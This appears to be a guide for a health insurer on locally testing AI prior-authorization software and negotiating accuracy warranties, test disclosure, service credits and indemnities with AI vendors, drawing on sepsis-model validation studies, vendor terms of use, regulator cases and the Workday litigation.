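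Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the cut-off used in the study, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

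According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The hospital cared about when patients actually fell ill. A buyer who compares only the two percentages would miss this difference, so any accuracy figure from a vendor should come with the definition of a right answer.

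A model's accuracy also depends on the patients it is used on. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average of 0.65. Within one group of nine hospitals, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses would most want the model to work, but the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse there.

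Vendors' figures are sometimes accurate. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's index of patient deterioration scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported, but its end-of-life index scored 0.76, well below the reported 0.89. Epic's second sepsis model performed about as well as Epic had reported. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86.

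Even so, the better model needed local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a cut-off copied from another health system could have been badly wrong. Sepsis was rare enough that between 74% and 87% of flagged visits were false alarms. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A buyer should ask which cases a vendor excluded and count them as failures if the system will encounter them in use.

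A good local test for the insurer uses recent requests drawn at random from its own queue. The system runs in the background, and the people deciding the requests don't see its suggestions. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times by the engineer Spurthi Tallam recommends separate results for routine and difficult cases, because a combined result from an unknown mix doesn't predict accuracy on either kind. The insurer will also have to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, or when the coverage rules or the patients change. The ICO advises deployers to check more often where a wrong output would do more harm. Acceptance tests in the contract, covered in a later section, can make the vendor cooperate.

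### How many cases it takes

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate were 1%, its chance of getting through 300 random cases without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean run of 300 therefore supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. Even one error would raise this upper limit considerably. For a clean run, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

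| Cases tested | Limit on the error rate if there are no errors | Limit if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A range is easier to give when the system makes more errors. If it gets 970 of 1,000 cases right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from roughly 95.8% to 97.9%, so the result does not prove that the system meets a 97% threshold. If the insurer requires the bottom of the interval to be above 97%, the system must get about 981 right. A system that only just meets the threshold is likely to fail this test, which is hard on the vendor, but a looser rule would leave patients to bear the uncertainty.

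The precision of each estimate depends on the number of relevant cases. In the insurer's test of 1,000 requests, 900 were valid and the system let through 855 of them. The interval for its specificity is about 93.4% to 96.2%, which excludes the cautious threshold of 98% but just includes 96%. Only 100 requests failed the rules, so the interval for its sensitivity is much wider, about 83% to 94%.

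Someone has to decide the right answer in every case, and this accounts for most of the cost. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on a file, 1,000 files take about 333 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many files. Rare conditions require even more labelling. At a base rate of 1%, an organisation that wants 300 real cases from a random sample must label about 30,000 files, which would take 10,000 hours at the same pace.

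The panel can save time by sampling suggested refusals and approvals separately. To estimate how many suggested refusals are wrong, it needs to read only suggested refusals, and 300 of them take 100 hours. To estimate how many cases were missed, it can read a smaller random sample of the approvals and scale up the result. The insurer cannot pool the two samples and quote one accuracy figure, because suggested refusals would be far more common in the pool than in the queue.

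### Subgroups and repeated tries

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that 45 of the insurer's 900 valid requests came with notes translated from another language, and that the system wrongly flagged 14 of those 45 and 31 of the other 855. The overall rate of wrong flags is still 5%, but it is 31% for patients with translated notes and under 4% for everyone else.

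The insurer should therefore repeat the test for legally protected groups, such as those defined by age, sex, race or disability, and for types of case the software might handle poorly. Gitau gives the example of a model that could do well on typical plasma cells, which doctors count to diagnose a blood cancer, but fail on an unusual form most common in aggressive disease. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the second sepsis model's performance in the four health systems varied with each group's rate of sepsis. They found no major sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity made a separate difference.

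Testing subgroups takes many more cases because each group needs a large enough sample of its own. A random sample of 1,000 patients contains about 50 people from a group that makes up 5% of patients, and finding no errors in 50 cases is only enough to support an error rate below about 6%. Deployers can deliberately sample more cases from small groups. If a group has too few cases to test, the honest course is to treat the threshold as unmet for that group and have a clinician decide its requests without a suggestion from the system.

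Generative AI adds another difficulty because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants, those models' scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

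Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The figures also don't carry over directly to insurance files, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. Still, if an insurer's software gives different answers about the same patient on different days, a score based on one try per question would not reveal the problem.

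This kind of test also costs little, because no clinician has to read the files. The insurer can run each file several times, then change something that should not matter, such as the order of the documents or the patient's name, and run it again. If the suggestion switches between approval and refusal, at least one of the answers is wrong. A system that gives consistent answers can still be wrong, because it may repeat the same mistake.

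### When the right answer is in doubt

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing the right answer. For some decisions the answer becomes clear later, as when a borrower repays a loan. But whether a treatment is medically necessary is a matter of judgement, and experts disagree. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 outside experts judged whether chatbot conversations passed or failed tests of behaviour such as support for learning. Two experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the test.

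Deployers commonly settle such disagreements by majority vote. Gitau objects that this hides which cases were borderline, so a system that scores 94% against the resulting labels agrees with one panel's consensus 94% of the time but isn't necessarily right that often. Tallam points out that five reviewers with the same misunderstanding will agree perfectly, so even unanimous labels can be wrong. Tallam also cites an analysis of 284 research papers on AI-written text, which found that more than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed.

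The answer key can contain plain errors too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a large set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. People disputed the official answer to 20% of the questions whose answer was a number, and to 52% of those that every tested model failed. A vendor can therefore reasonably ask for a recheck of the cases its system got wrong. But rechecking only those cases can raise the score and never lower it, because it misses cases where the system and the key made the same mistake. The panel should also recheck a sample of the cases the system appeared to get right.

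The most avoidable mistake is letting the people who write the answer key see the system's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect with 410 crowdworkers, who identified themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Some worked alone and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 output against both sets of labels, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

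The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident in their answers. They also changed the results. People working alone found four passages in which speakers had based their vaccine decisions on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and specialists might be less influenced. Some suggestions may also have improved the answers, but the study's design could not show this.

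The second sepsis model raises a similar worry. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other signs, staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals introduced the model, so a large distortion is less likely.

If a vendor reports that clinicians at other insurers agreed with 98% of its suggestions, those clinicians had seen the suggestions first, so the figure could reflect automation bias as easily as accuracy. The insurer's own records have the same flaw once the system is in use. For the test, two clinicians should decide each file independently, without seeing the suggestion, and a third should settle any differences. The insurer should also record how often the first two disagreed. If they disagreed on 10% of files, a two-point difference between competing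 systems may mean very little. Files on which careful clinicians still disagree are poor candidates for any suggested refusal, and the insurer can report them separately instead of including them in the score.

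## Why vendors resist guaranteeing a minimum accuracy

An insurer whose local test shows that a system meets its threshold will want the vendor to promise that the system will keep meeting it. This promise is usually a warranty, a contractual promise about a product that gives the buyer a remedy if the vendor breaks it. Vendors rarely warrant accuracy in their standard terms, and several state there that outputs may be wrong.

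### What the standard terms promise

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals who use ChatGPT outside most of Europe, warn that outputs may be inaccurate "given the probabilistic nature of machine learning". Users must evaluate each output, with human review as appropriate, before using or sharing it. They must not rely on an output about someone to make decisions with legal or other material effects on that person, such as those about credit, a job, insurance or medical care. A nurse at the insurer who pastes a patient's file into a personal account and acts on the answer breaches these terms, even if the nurse checks the answer carefully.

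Businesses sign a different agreement. OpenAI's version for US federal agencies, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and suitable. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but expressly does not promise accurate outputs. With some exceptions, it limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's general business agreement of May 2025 has the same clauses. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect in January 2026, so a buyer should work from that one. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) mentioned human review as a way to evaluate outputs, but the 2025 and federal agreements leave the method to the customer.

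Microsoft makes its customers responsible for the design and use of any application they build with its AI services. If a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage, customers use the services at their own risk. They must also cover Microsoft's costs from any resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. This clause might apply to a wrongly refused transplant but would not apply to a wrongly refused loan.

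Microsoft and Google require some human involvement in sensitive decisions. In the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services, Microsoft forbids decisions "without appropriate human oversight" if they may seriously affect a person's legal position, finances, job prospects or rights. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision in fields such as health care, insurance and employment. Neither document defines the oversight it requires, while Anthropic specifies a qualified reviewer.

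Companies that build products on other companies' models use similar language. IPsoft, which sells automation software, tells customers that it has not tested or verified outputs and does not guarantee their accuracy. It says customers should check the outputs independently.

These examples seem typical, though the figures on the wider market are rough. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's legal technology centre CodeX, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with online software contracts generally. The data came from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts for fairness.

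| Term | AI contracts | Online software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Contract caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

Mack does not give the date of the sample or the number of AI contracts in it. If there were 100, the difference between 88% and 81% could easily be chance. The difference between 17% and 42% would be hard to attribute to chance even with 50 contracts, if the sample was random. But contracts on a certification platform may not resemble the whole market.

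The figures also don't measure accuracy warranties. A promise that a product matches its documentation covers accuracy only if the documentation includes an accuracy figure. OpenAI makes this promise and disclaims accuracy in the same section of its agreement. This kind of warranty may become more useful in the EU from December 2027, when vendors of most high-risk systems must state an accuracy level in the instructions for use. A buyer would want the contract to count those instructions as documentation.

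### Whether a vendor can promise a rate

Mack reports that vendors argue rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. A vendor can still promise a maximum error rate, even though it would be foolish to promise that every suggestion will be right. Manufacturers of electronic components have long promised maximum defect rates. They agree on the rate with the buyer, who tests a random sample from each batch.

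Chance gives the vendor a reason to promise less than it expects to deliver. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time and the parties test it on 1,000 random cases. If the contract requires a score of 97%, the system will fail nearly half of such tests through bad luck. If the contract requires 96%, it will fail about 3% of them. The probabilistic nature of AI therefore justifies a margin of about a percentage point here, and a smaller one if the test is larger, but it doesn't justify refusing to guarantee any number.

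Vendors have a better argument that accuracy depends on the customer. The first Epic sepsis model's performance varied widely even among hospitals in one group, so a single figure for all of them would have been wrong for some. Accuracy also depends on the instructions the customer gives the system. A company that sells a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer uses it to summarise letters or to assess transplant requests, and it can hardly guarantee accuracy on a task it has never seen.

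This argument is much weaker for a company that sells only prior authorization software. It knows the task, it probably wrote the model's instructions, and it can test the system on the insurer's past requests before signing. It still has good reason not to guarantee what share of suggested refusals will be right, because that share changes with the proportion of the insurer's requests that should be refused, even if the software stays the same. It could more fairly guarantee sensitivity and specificity on an agreed type of request.

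Vendors also want exceptions for bad data from the customer. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's guide to contracts in which a vendor uses AI to do work for a customer, gives the example of a financial model built on the customer's flawed figures. That exception is fair in principle, but an insurer should read the wording closely. Medical files often arrive incomplete, and an exception for "incomplete records" could cover many of the wrong refusals that the insurer most wants to prevent.

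Even with a fixed set of files, the parties may disagree about which suggestions were wrong. If careful clinicians disagree on 10% of files, the same system may score 97% with one marker and 93% with another. A vendor will worry that a customer who wants a refund will mark harshly. This is a strong objection to a warranty on judgements of medical necessity, but a weak one for facts that anyone can look up, such as whether the file shows six weeks of physiotherapy. If a vendor refuses to warrant accuracy on those facts, customers should ask why.

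### What the vendor controls

An application vendor may not control the model its product runs on. OpenAI reserves the right to update its services. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Microsoft may make commercially reasonable changes to its services. Neither company is likely to know that an update has lowered accuracy from 97% to 95% on one insurer's spinal scan requests, and it isn't clear that such a drop would count as a material reduction.

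This is a serious problem for the application vendor, but a poor reason to leave the risk with the insurer. The vendor chose the model and can often test a new version before switching to it, while the insurer may not know the model has changed. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the party that controls the model, its updates and its technical testing should bear a corresponding share of the liability. On that view, changes to the model make a warranty more important, since the insurer can learn little about its current system from a test run before the update.

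Vendors have a stronger objection to guaranteeing the reviewer's work, because the customer hires, trains and supervises the reviewer. Morgan Lewis suggests making the vendor responsible for whether its product meets the specification and the customer responsible for how it uses the product, including any failure to carry out an agreed human review. This division is sensible for most software.

A contract that excludes losses resulting from the customer's own decisions can leave a deployer with no compensation when the AI only makes suggestions. A wrong suggestion harms a patient only if the reviewer misses the mistake or approves the suggestion without looking. Either way, the customer made the final decision, so the exclusion may cover every case in which a patient is wrongly refused. The vendor would then never have to pay for a harmful error, despite having promised a level of accuracy.

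The parties can avoid this by measuring accuracy before the reviewer is involved. A background test compares the system's suggestions with the panel's answers, so the reviewer's conduct can't affect the score. The vendor can reasonably refuse responsibility for what happens to each patient afterwards, but that doesn't justify refusing to guarantee a score on the test.

The vendor also has some influence over the reviewer's conduct. It usually designs the screen, and may decide whether the reviewer sees the relevant page of the file or only a recommendation to refuse. The EU AI Act accordingly requires vendors of high-risk systems to design them for effective oversight.

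### Losses much larger than the fee

The money may explain vendors' reluctance better than anything else. Suppose a deployer pays $50,000 a year for software that suggests outcomes in 20,000 decisions, or $2.50 per decision. The vendor promises 97% accuracy and delivers 96%. One percentage point of 20,000 is 200, so there are 200 more wrong decisions than the vendor promised. If each one costs $5,000, the loss is:

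20,000 × 1% × $5,000 = $1,000,000

That loss is 20 times the vendor's annual fee. If the vendor had agreed to cover such losses in full, ten extra mistakes, a shortfall of 0.05 percentage points in accuracy, would wipe out its fee. But if the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the deployer can recover at most 5% of its loss. Mondaq describes a similar problem for an employer that pays $100,000 a year for screening software and faces a discrimination claim. The legal defence, internal investigation and disruption to hiring could easily cost more than the cap.

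The example assumes that reviewers catch none of the mistakes. If they catch half, the loss falls to $500,000. They would have to catch 95% for the loss to equal the fee.

Proving that the vendor had fallen short would also be expensive. Suppose the vendor promises 97% accuracy but the system achieves only 96%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5% risk of wrongly finding one when accuracy is 97%, the deployer would need about 2,000 labelled cases. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every case, the labelling would take about 667 hours. At $100 an hour, the test would cost about $67,000, which is more than the price of the software.

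The vendor's total exposure is larger still, because one fault can affect all its customers at once. If it has 200 customers like this one, it collects $10 million a year. A single bad update that lowers accuracy by one percentage point for all of them for a year would cause losses of $200 million. Clinicians make mistakes too, but those at 200 different insurers are unlikely to get worse in the same month. Insurance usually works by pooling customers whose losses are unrelated, so it works badly for this risk.

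This is a good argument for limiting the vendor's liability. A small company that promised to cover every loss would go bankrupt long before it had paid them all, so its promise would be worth little to the customer. But a vendor can limit what it pays and still commit to a minimum accuracy, for example by offering to correct the fault or refund the fee. The next section covers such compromises, and insurance.

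The vendor could also charge for the risk. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance of the one-point shortfall, full cover has an expected cost of $100,000, and charging for that would triple the price. Some deployers might think this worth paying. Those that don't are choosing to carry the risk themselves, so it's somewhat unfair of them to complain that the vendor won't cover it for $2.50 per decision.

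All this assumes that wrong decisions cost the deployer money, as they do when they lead a lender to make bad loans. But a health insurer that wrongly refuses a $5,000 treatment saves $5,000 unless someone challenges the refusal, and few patients do. The patient, who has no say in the contract, bears most of the harm. The insurer therefore has less reason to insist on a warranty against wrong refusals, which may partly explain why vendors seldom have to give one.

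### Accuracy that vendors advertise

Buyers reply that vendors know more about their products' failures than anyone else. Morgan Lewis describes the customer's view that the vendor selected the models and is best placed to test the output. The vendor may also have seen the product fail at many other organisations, while each customer sees only its own cases. A vendor that will not commit to any figure may know that its accuracy is poor, may never have measured it, or may consider the fee too low for the risk. Asking for the test results separately from the warranty can help a buyer tell which reason applies, since a vendor worried only about liability should still be willing to show them.

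Vendors that advertise accuracy find it harder to defend refusing to guarantee a minimum. But a figure in a sales presentation generally does not become part of the contract. OpenAI's business agreement, for example, replaces all earlier written or oral communications on its subject, and many commercial contracts have a similar clause. A buyer who chose a product for its advertised accuracy may therefore have no contractual claim if the figure was wrong.

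Microsoft had a milder version of this problem with Copilot, its AI assistant. In its terms for individual users, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told them not to rely on it for important advice. TechRound contrasted this with an earnings call in which Microsoft's chief executive praised the accuracy of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft replied that the phrase was left over from an earlier product and that the company would change it. The contrast is a little unfair because Microsoft 365 Copilot is a different product and, as Office Watch points out, the phrase did not apply to all Copilot users.

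Regulators can act against advertised accuracy figures even when the buyer has no claim under the contract. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained a serious invented statement. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed that if it advertised such measures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

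To support a claim that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe error, at 95% confidence, a tester needs to check about 300,000 random summaries and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, so a hospital would have had reason to question the claim. The result would also depend heavily on which errors the vendor counted as severe.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general-purpose text, about as good as a coin toss if half the texts are AI-written. Workado had claimed that it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and encyclopedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify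 only academic writing. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

Workado's tool may well have worked better on academic writing, but the company was wrong to advertise one accuracy figure for all customers. Vendors refuse to give accuracy warranties because, they say, accuracy varies with the customer's material. A vendor that believes this makes any general figure meaningless shouldn't advertise one.

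Both cases give buyers limited help. They show that a company can get into trouble for an accuracy claim it cannot support, but they don't require any product to reach a minimum accuracy, and a vendor can avoid the problem by publishing no figures.

### Suggestion-only use and the vendor's liability

Limiting an AI system to suggestions can protect vendors as well as patients, because the vendor can argue that the customer made the decision and should be held responsible for it.

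Some vendors' terms make customers responsible for checking outputs. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* describe the outputs of Co-Scientist, a research tool, as "suggestions" that customers may not use without actively reviewing and adapting them. Customers are solely responsible for verifying accuracy. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and exercise independent professional judgement about patients, "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They also prohibit users from having it analyse medical images or certain medical signals.

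These conditions closely resemble the American criteria for exempting clinical software from medical device rules. They make the clinician responsible and plausibly also help OpenAI stay outside device regulation, though OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason. They do nothing to ensure that a clinician with 60 patients verifies anything.

An American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests how far this protection goes. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully to many employers that used it, sued Workday in 2023, and other applicants later joined. Mondaq reports that they allege its tools discriminate by age, race, sex and disability. One of Mobley's rejections allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

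Workday argued that the federal discrimination claims could not apply to it because it supplied software and was not the employer. In July 2024 the court allowed the main claims to proceed. It held that Workday could plausibly be an agent of the employers, because they had delegated to its tools part of the traditional work of hiring, such as screening and recommending candidates. On this reasoning, a company that scores or ranks applicants may be liable even if it calls itself a software provider, while one that only stores CVs faces little risk.

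In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claims together as a nationwide group. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, which gives some idea of how many people one vendor's product can affect. According to Mondaq, in June 2026 the court again let significant parts of the case continue, and it refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on an issue of age discrimination law.

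No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they do. The case is also about discrimination rather than accuracy. A tool could predict an employer's choices very accurately and still discriminate if the employer's past choices were discriminatory. The agency argument also depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it may not help a patient whose insurer used software to refuse a scan.

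Still, the case weakens the argument that a vendor can't be responsible for a decision because its product only made a recommendation. The EU's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores had a similar effect. In both cases, the court considered what the software contributed in practice. A vendor whose customers nearly always follow its product's recommendations now has more reason to worry about how carefully they review them.

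A vendor can respond by improving its product or by using the contract to shift the cost back to the customer. Under the May 2025 agreement, business customers must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the applications they build or the outputs, and the liability cap does not apply to this obligation. If an insurer built its own prior authorization tool on OpenAI's model and a patient sued both companies over a wrong refusal, the insurer could have to pay for both. Its own claim against OpenAI for inaccurate outputs would be weak and generally capped at a year's fees. The federal version omits the customer's obligation, probably because US law restricts government agencies from making such open-ended promises, but a private buyer would have to negotiate for the same treatment.

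## What a contract can require in place of a blanket guarantee

A vendor that won't guarantee its accuracy in general may still agree to narrower commitments. Some, such as handing over its test results, cost it almost nothing. Others could cost it more than the whole fee, and few vendors will accept those unless they can charge a high price or insure against the loss.

### Test results and acceptance tests

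Disclosure of test results is the easiest commitment to obtain, because the vendor risks only some embarrassment, and a claim for misrepresentation if the results are false. The buyer learns the system's sensitivity and specificity, how the vendor defined a right answer, and which cases it left out. The White House budget office already tells federal agencies to ask vendors of large language models for documents that include benchmark scores, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Those scores won't help an insurer much, because general benchmarks don't resemble the requests it receives.

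A vendor can also choose which test results to show. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and the vendor runs ten tests of 200 cases each. The best of the ten will typically score about 97% by luck alone. The buyer should ask for the results of every test of the current version and attach them to the contract so that they have legal force.

In an acceptance test, the buyer runs the system on its own cases and can reject the system if it misses the contract's threshold. The vendor may lose the sale, but its exposure ends once the system passes. The buyer learns how the system performs before its staff depend on it.

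The test is less reliable if the vendor has already seen some of the cases. If a fifth of the files have leaked and the system gets all of those right, a system that is 95% accurate on unseen files will score 96%. When the vendor hosts the software, it receives the files during the test, so the buyer needs new ones for the next test. The contract should also limit the number of attempts, because a system with a 5% chance of passing a test it should fail has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

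The buyer should also check whether the contract treats silence as acceptance. Two clinicians working full time need about four weeks to label 1,000 files, so if the contract allows ten days for objections, the insurer will have accepted the system before it has the test results.

### Floors and service credits

A floor is a minimum score that the system must keep meeting after acceptance. Vendors have the least reason to reject one for a narrow task whose answers anyone can check, such as extracting the dates of physiotherapy sessions from a patient's file. If the score falls below the floor, the vendor is in breach of warranty. This gives the buyer an enforceable promise about a step on which many refusals depend, although software that reads the file correctly can still make a bad suggestion.

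This promise can be nearly worthless if it covers only average accuracy. Suppose the software extracts 20 items from each file, getting 19 of them right 99.5% of the time and the physiotherapy record right 70% of the time. The average is 98%, which would satisfy most buyers, but in 30% of files the software misreads the one item that decides whether the patient gets a spinal scan. Even if the errors were spread evenly and at random, a third of files would contain at least one. The floor should therefore apply separately to each item that can lead to a refusal, and to any group of patients for whom the local test gave poor results.

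Cloud companies often give service credits, which are discounts on the fee, when their services are unavailable for too long. A contract can do the same for accuracy by requiring a test every quarter and a credit if the score is below an agreed minimum. The vendor risks some of its revenue, and the buyer gets regular measurements that it might otherwise put off.

A credit for missed accuracy is usually trivial compared with the buyer's loss. The deployer in the previous section paid $50,000 a year for its software ($12,500 a quarter) and lost $1 million a year ($250,000 a quarter) if accuracy was one percentage point short. A 10% credit for one quarter would be $1,250, or half a percent of the loss. Labelling 300 files to prove the shortfall would cost about $10,000, so the credit alone would not justify measuring accuracy. Credits are more useful as a trigger for something larger, such as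 a right to leave with a refund after two bad quarters in a row. The buyer should also check that the credit is not its only remedy, as it often is in standard cloud terms.

### Model changes and exit

Test results go out of date if the vendor replaces the model. The buyer can ask for notice before a change, a period in which both versions are available, and a repeat of the test. These terms cost the vendor more than a credit would, because it has to run two versions and delay its updates. They give the buyer a chance to catch a drop in accuracy before it affects patients.

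The notice is useful only if it gives the insurer time to test the new version, but the insurer can compare two versions quickly. It runs both on the same 1,000 files, and its clinicians label only the files on which the versions disagree. Labelling 40 such files takes about 13 hours. If the only possible suggestions are to approve or refuse, exactly one version is right on each of these files. If the old version was right on 25 and the new one on 15, accuracy across the 1,000 files has fallen by one percentage point. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the insurer might want to run more files before objecting.

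Notice clauses often cover only a new model. Changing the vendor's instructions to the model can alter its suggestions just as much, so the clause should cover those changes too.

A right to suspend use or end the contract is harder to get because it threatens the vendor's future income. It lets the buyer stop a faulty system at once, provided the contract doesn't require proof of a breach first. Fees should stop during a suspension, and the vendor should have to return the buyer's data in a format that other software can read. Staffing is often the obstacle to using this right. An insurer with 1,000 requests a week, each taking ten minutes to read, needs about four full-time clinicians to manage without the software, and it can't realistically suspend use if it let them go when the software arrived.

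### Indemnities and the division of risk by control

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Few vendors would indemnify a buyer against all inaccurate outputs, but a vendor might cover a specified error that it can prevent, such as a suggested refusal that cites a document the file does not contain. The parties could fix a sum for each such error so that the buyer would not have to prove the resulting loss. At $500 each, 200 errors would cost the vendor $100,000, or two years' fees in the example above, and a cap at that level would keep the vendor's risk manageable. The indemnity would give the buyer little protection if the vendor couldn't pay or if the exclusions covered most of the likely claims.

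Morgan Lewis would divide losses according to what each party controls. The vendor would be responsible for producing the output, which includes using the agreed models and testing its work properly. The customer would be responsible for how it uses the output, including any changes it makes afterwards and any use outside the agreed purpose. For example, if a vendor's AI writes software with a security flaw, the vendor would be liable for the flaw in the code as delivered, but the customer would be liable if it modified the code and didn't recheck it.

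Morgan Lewis would have the vendor correct an ordinary defect first, with any further liability falling under the contract's general cap. Higher caps could apply to particular risks, such as breaches of data protection or regulatory rules. A buyer making sensitive decisions should press for the higher cap on regulatory breaches, because a wrong refusal may break insurance law as well as the contract.

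The exclusions carry a risk for the customer. Morgan Lewis would exclude claims that result from the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review before anyone acts on the output. This is fair to the vendor, which could otherwise have to pay for the mistakes of a customer that had dismissed its reviewers. But the customer can also lose its remedy if a review is hurried, because the vendor will argue that a clinician who spent 40 seconds on a file did not carry out the agreed review. The vendor may well hold logs that show how long the clinician spent.

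Hurried reviews also account for most of the errors that get through. Suppose the system wrongly suggests refusing 100 patients. The clinicians read half of the files carefully and catch 80% of the errors in them, and they skim the other half and catch 10%. Ten errors get past the careful reviews and 45 get past the hurried ones, so the insurer wrongly refuses 55 patients but can claim only for the ten whose files the clinicians read carefully.

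A buyer can reduce this risk by limiting the exclusion to cases where the vendor proves that the missing review caused the loss. The contract should also define the review by things the deployer can record, such as opening the cited documents and writing a reason, because the parties may disagree about what "careful review" means. A fairer rule might make the vendor pay for the errors that a proper review would have missed. In the example, those are 20 of the 100 errors, but the parties can calculate this number only if someone has measured the reviewers' detection rate. The simplest protection is still to base the main remedy on a test of the system alone.

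### The US government's AI clause

The US federal government has far more bargaining power than an insurer, but its standard AI clause does not set a minimum accuracy either. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published the first draft in March 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could test a system at any time on its own benchmarks, without showing them to the contractor, and suspend use until the contractor had dealt with any performance problems. Contractors had to use reasonable effort to provide 30 days' access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days for a minor one. The draft also required "commercial efforts" to ensure that systems were truthful and ideologically neutral.

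Contractors objected to most of this. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* called the testing a "black box" in which a company could fail on criteria it had never seen. If the government ended a contract because a system broke the neutrality and truthfulness rules, the contractor would also have to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, which might far exceed what it had earned. The group argued that 30 days' notice of model changes was unworkable because contractors often don't know when a model developer makes a small update. It asked for published standards and a chance to fix problems.

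The objection to secret tests is half right. GSA's draft kept the task, the measure, the pass mark and the test cases secret. A contractor should know the first three, but it shouldn't see the test cases, since it could then tune the system to them. The group also said that without continuous testing, a contractor might not notice that a small update had made a model more biased. That objection is weaker, because the risk is a good reason to test continuously.

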